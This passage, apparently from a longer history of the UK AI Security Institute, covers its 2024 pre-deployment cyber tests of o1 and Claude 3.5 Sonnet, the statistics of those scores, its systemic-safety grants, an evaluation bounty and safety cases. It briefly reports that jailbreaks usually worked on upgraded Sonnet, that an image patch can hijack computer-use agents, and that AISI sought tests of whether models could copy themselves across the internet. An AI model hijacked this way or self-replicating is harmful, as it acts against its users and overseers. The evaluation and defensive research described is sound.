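o1 scored 57% on general reasoning, about the same as o1-preview, and 2% on machine learning tasks, the same as upgraded Sonnet. AISI wrote that it had not had enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. o1's strongest result came in the American tests, where it solved 45% of 40 public security challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* described o1 as otherwise largely on a par with the models already available.

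### Reading the scores

The cyber percentages are Pass@10 scores, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. A model that usually fails can get a high score, because a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt gives about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

US AISI and UK AISI justified the measure by noting that for many tasks a user can easily check whether the model has succeeded, and try again if it hasn't. This is reasonable for an attacker practising in private, but against a real target, nine failed attempts might alert the defenders before the tenth.

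Pass@10 scores on individual tasks also depend heavily on luck. On one non-expert challenge, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in one attempt out of ten and received full credit, while o1 failed all ten attempts and received none. But a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so o1 could have been just as good at that challenge.

The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. On 14 apprentice challenges, 36% means five solved and 29% means four, so the upgraded Sonnet's lead over its predecessor was a single challenge. US AISI and UK AISI expressed the uncertainty as a standard error, which indicates how much a score might have varied if the evaluators had happened to pick different tasks of the same kind. They took the standard deviation of the task scores and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes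 in 14, the calculation is:

√(0.357 × 0.643) / √14 = 0.479 / 3.742 ≈ 0.128

The upgraded model scored 36%, give or take about 13 percentage points, which was seven points higher than its predecessor. Because both models attempted the same challenges, it is fairer to compare them challenge by challenge. Even in the most favourable case, where the upgraded model solved everything its predecessor did plus one more, the standard error of the seven-point lead would be about seven points. The result is compatible with either a real improvement or none.

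Scores based on so few challenges change easily. In the December report, upgraded Sonnet's apprentice score rose ten points to 46%, although the model had not changed. US AISI and UK AISI counted 13 apprentice challenges this time, one fewer than before, and 46% of 13 is six successes, one more than before. The institutes did not explain the change.

They also published two different apprentice scores for o1. The summary of the cyber results gives 46%, the same as upgraded Sonnet, but the detailed results give 36%, which NIST repeated. The 36% is probably a mistake, because there were 13 challenges, and solving four would give 31% and solving five would give 38%. o1 did score 36% on the apprentice challenges that involved discovering vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

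The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On AISI's software and reasoning tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, o1-preview succeeded in 60% of single attempts on average, upgraded Sonnet in 58% and o1 in 55%. With Pass@10, o1 scored 84%, upgraded Sonnet 81% and o1-preview 80%. All these gaps are within the margin of error.

In late 2024 the best models, given several tries, could solve most security problems suitable for a technically minded beginner and a minority of those that required a year or more of professional experience. At apprentice level, GPT-4o scored 0% and upgraded Sonnet scored 36%, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. But the scores cannot be used to rank models within a few points of each other, and the institutes warned readers against doing so. They had tuned their agents mostly to the two versions of Sonnet in the first exercise, which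 could have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. The scores also do not measure how much a model would help a real attacker, which AISI planned to study with human uplift trials.

### Effect on the releases

There is no public evidence that the joint tests changed either release. The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before the launches, but neither report recommended a delay or listed changes the developer had made in response. Both reports carried a disclaimer that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release.

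Upgraded Sonnet is the more telling case, because the institutes had found that jailbreaks usually worked and Anthropic released it anyway. That may have been sensible, since the model's measured abilities were modest and rival models with similar weaknesses were already on sale. Anthropic may also have fixed particular problems privately. TIME pointed out that AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, so outsiders could not tell whether its testing made models safer. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving said, and he thought that was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

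Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that AISI had run "several" joint testing exercises with the US government, but the two governments published reports on only these two models that year. Early access remained uneven afterwards. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, Google DeepMind did not give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March 2025, although the company said it had shared the model with the institute. In April 2026, Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, a model it was keeping from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and that AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced it.

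## Paying for research outside the institute

In 2024, AISI tested only the abilities and safeguards of individual models. In May, the government announced that AISI would also pay outside researchers to study the places where people would use those models, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. AISI called this subject systemic AI safety.

### Systemic AI safety

AISI used cyberattacks to explain the difference between model evaluations and systemic work. A model evaluation tests whether a model can help somebody carry out an attack. Systemic work examines how exposed critical infrastructure is to attacks and how to protect it, perhaps with AI. The results can be very different. A model that is good at hacking might do little damage to a hospital that can patch its software quickly and work on paper for a day, while a much weaker model could shut down one that can do neither.

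AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a guide for applicants, used the example of misinformation to show which projects were in scope. Applicants could propose ways to help people recognise and trust legitimate content even when much AI output was unreliable, but training a model to make fewer false statements was out of scope. The guide also suggested studying how insurers could price the risks of AI, how to label AI agents so that others could identify them, and what a service should do if an AI system it relied on suddenly stopped working. AISI wanted applicants to look two to five years ahead and was less interested in very advanced abilities that might take much longer to arrive.

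The UK government acknowledged in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) that AISI had so far concentrated on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm, although the danger also depends on the systems around the models. Systemic work also had a practical advantage, because nobody needs an AI company's permission to make a hospital harder to attack.

### From Seoul to the 20 awards

Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for the grants at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, Shahar Avin would lead the programme with Summerfield. Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who had worked at Google, joined AISI on secondment. The plan was to start with about 20 exploratory grants and invite bids for larger projects later.

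Applications opened on 15 October, after the change of government, and closed on 26 November. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, described the grants as a way to build public trust so that the country could adopt AI faster. The UK government set aside £4 million for the first phase, enough for 20 projects at the maximum of £200,000 each, and promised the rest of the £8.5 million in later phases (*Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*).

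A project's leader had to work for a British organisation, which could be a university, business, charity or public body, and up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Recipients would own what they produced, but had to publicise their findings and release any software under an open-source licence. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, set out these terms in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of questions and answers for applicants. Two UKRI bodies ran the competition with AISI.

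More than 300 applications arrived, according to AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, and over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82. The timetable gave the reviewers less than three weeks. UKRI had warned that it might make part of this cut at random, as some funders do when many proposals are too close to rank. The announcement does not say whether it did. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the 82.

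AISI made the final choice and funded 20 projects. Fewer than 7% of all applicants and about a quarter of those shortlisted succeeded. UKRI had said that AISI would base its decision on the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims, so AISI could pass over a highly rated proposal in favour of one closer to its interests.

The government had planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025. AISI published the list under the new name it took in mid-February, so the announcement came at least two weeks late. Universities led 17 of the projects. The others went to the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newton's Tree, and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In May 2024 the government had named the Turing Institute as a partner to deliver the programme, but its October announcement mentioned only the UKRI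 bodies.

### Four of the projects

The 20 projects ranged from risk training for trade union members to the privacy of smart glasses and other wearable devices. The Turing Institute's study of disinformation during security incidents has had the most visible results so far. In July 2024, an attacker murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and riots followed in many English towns. Sam Stockwell, one of the project's leaders, wrote in Intersec (2026) that false information had spread alongside AI-generated songs telling people to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. AI-generated images showed white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims.

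Stockwell's team found AI-made threats of this kind in at least 15 crises around the world, including Southport. In November 2025 it used its work on the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran to advise Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*). Its main report followed in February 2026. The researchers concluded that the government's crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of these threats, and asked for a separate strategy with clear protocols (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They also wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to investigate AI's role in fake news (The Independent, *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*).

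This is close to what AISI had asked for, a study of a weakness in society with proposals for fixing it. The count of 15 crises shows that such material is common, but does not measure how much disorder it causes. Rumours that did not involve AI also spread after Southport, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

Adel Bibi's team at Oxford studied AI agents that operate computers. These agents can send emails, make bank payments and book travel, so someone who takes control of one can do whatever its owner has allowed it to do. Bibi told the Oxford Robotics Institute, in *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, that the team would look for ways to attack such agents, develop new tests and work towards certifying them as safe. *MIP against Agent* (2025), which credits the AISI grant with supporting Bibi, describes one such attack, in which a malicious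 patch in an image hijacks the agent. The paper came out in March 2025, weeks after the first grants were due to be paid, so much of the work was probably already under way.

HSE's science centre and a partner, Emlyn Square, took on a project about AI in high-hazard workplaces such as chemical plants, where a wrong recommendation from an AI system could contribute to an explosion. HSE now lists AISI-supported research on AI in places where major accidents can happen, which is probably the same project under a different title. It also plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI. HSE has not said that the research shaped the guidance, but a regulator that funds or conducts research is at least well placed to use the findings.

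The most philosophical project came from Ruth Chang, an Oxford professor of jurisprudence, and the roboticist Nick Hawes. Most AI systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Suppose a hiring committee cannot say whether a brilliant theorist or an inspiring teacher would be better. If the two were equal, any small improvement in the theorist's record, such as one more publication, should tip the decision to the theorist. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the two were not equal.

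A system that gives every candidate a score can only produce a ranking or a tie, so it cannot represent a choice like this. In Chang's model, the system would flag a hard choice and prompt the committee to decide which values mattered most, then use the answer in later decisions. The team was also building a prototype app to help people with personal dilemmas. *The Parity Model*, an article from Oxford's Faculty of Law, described the project as a relatively modest, one-year effort using simplified "toy" models.

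*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises two objections to Chang's wider view that machines should stop and wait for a human when they face a hard choice. First, people have long relied on algorithms that cannot recognise hard choices. Second, stopping for a human often defeats the purpose of automating a decision. This second objection has more force for a system that makes thousands of small decisions than for a hiring committee, where people are already meeting to decide.

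The project also fits awkwardly into the programme. AISI had distinguished systemic safety from making AI models themselves safer, but Chang argued that "We need to change AI at the design level." Several other projects examined how AI agents compete or cooperate, which AISI did count as systemic, though much of that work also consists of testing models. Judging by their titles, the 20 projects mostly left AISI's own example of systemic safety unstudied. None dealt with a power grid, and the one on clinical AI was about overseeing language models in healthcare rather than protecting hospitals from attack.

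### The missing second phase

Only the first £4 million was clearly spent as planned. In mid-2025, AISI's *Grants* listed the 20 projects as under way and applications as closed, with no date for another round. In a later update to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, Werner (2024) wrote that the government had confirmed a second phase in July 2025, but there seems to be no official announcement of one. Most likely, the programme ended after one round or its remaining £4.5 million went into something else.

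AISI kept giving grants. On 5 March 2025 it opened the £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits worldwide. The fund covered protecting critical systems from failure, as well as preventing misuse and strengthening safeguards. The UK government said the fund reinforced the institute's "renewed security focus". Some systemic work could therefore continue, but only as one of several areas the fund covered.

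Later in 2025, AISI and other funders launched the much larger Alignment Project. Its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each on average, to study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI had moved on to larger grants, as it had promised in 2024, but these funded research on the models themselves.

The first phase depended on the second. AISI said it was starting small because systemic safety barely existed as a field. It did not know which risks deserved the most money or who could study them, and it hoped to find research groups of which it had "little awareness". UKRI listed two main measures of success for the first phase: finding promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the subject. Recipients had to attend regular meetings and present their unfinished work to each other.

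Many small grants made sense because a single £4 million project would have required AISI to pick the most important problem before it had the evidence to do so. The 300 applications also suggested that plenty of researchers were willing to work on the subject, although some may have described their work as relevant only to get £200,000 in funding.

The same design was poorly suited to protecting anything within a year. After university overheads, £200,000 pays for perhaps one or two researchers for twelve months, and recruiting them can take several of those months. The projects also covered so many sectors that few could build on each other's results. A community formed this way needs more funding to stay together, and without larger grants to follow, AISI would have paid for exploratory work and then done little with the results.

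*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that renaming the institute removed civil society's concerns from its scope. The awards are some evidence against a strong version of this claim, since AISI announced them under its new name and they included projects on privacy, local government and AI risk training for union workers. But AISI had invited those proposals before it changed its name, and it prioritised security in its next fund.

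### A bounty for tests

In autumn 2024, AISI also offered bounties for finished tools. The bounties covered evaluations of how well a model could act on its own, such as whether it could copy itself across the internet, and better agent scaffolds, which AISI wanted so that its tests would not underestimate models.

Applicants first sent in a design. If AISI approved it, they received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test with feedback from AISI's staff. AISI would typically pay between £3,000 and £15,000 for a successful test, at £100 to £200 for each hour of development, and could pay more for exceptional work. Scaffolds had to work with Inspect so that AISI could use them immediately. Interest was higher than expected, and AISI moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December. It does not appear to have announced how many submissions it bought.

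The bounty was less risky for AISI than the grants because most of the money depended on a working product. That shifted the risk to applicants, who might spend weeks on a test and receive only their computing costs. The bounty probably suited experienced evaluation builders more than newcomers.

### Collaborators and safety cases

Under a third scheme, academics could work with AISI's researchers, usually for four to six months. *Academic Engagement* invited proposals on safeguards, safety cases and the science of evaluations. Applicants sent a CV and a 500-word research statement, and AISI would decide case by case whether to provide money or computing power. Early partners included Sergey Levine at Berkeley, who worked on reducing deception by models, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, who worked on "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. AISI also held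 workshops at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and turned the discussions into a list of open problems in AI security.

The three subjects in the call are related. By October, Irving was working on safety cases, structured arguments that engineers have long written for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer must state a claim, break it into smaller ones, and give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find the weakest step.

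The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is not capable enough to be dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a template for a "cyber inability argument" of this kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Identify the ways in which an attacker could use the model to do serious harm.
2. For each one, find tasks that the model would have to be able to do, and write tests that are no harder than those tasks.
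3. Show that the model fails the tests, even when skilled testers try to draw out its full ability.
4. Conclude that the model would not add much to the danger.

The third step depends on the science of evaluations, and AISI had admitted that it could not yet reliably draw out a model's full ability. The second step can also fail if an attacker finds a route that nobody thought to test. AISI's published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet included only a handful of cyber challenges at practitioner level or above, which would have been weak evidence that the model could not help a skilled attacker.

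Once a model can do the dangerous tasks, the developer can no longer make this argument and must instead show that its safeguards will stop people from using those abilities. That would have been even harder in 2024, because basic jailbreaks had worked easily in AISI's tests. A developer could still point to other protections, such as monitoring accounts for misuse or limiting who can use the model, but it would need evidence that those worked too.
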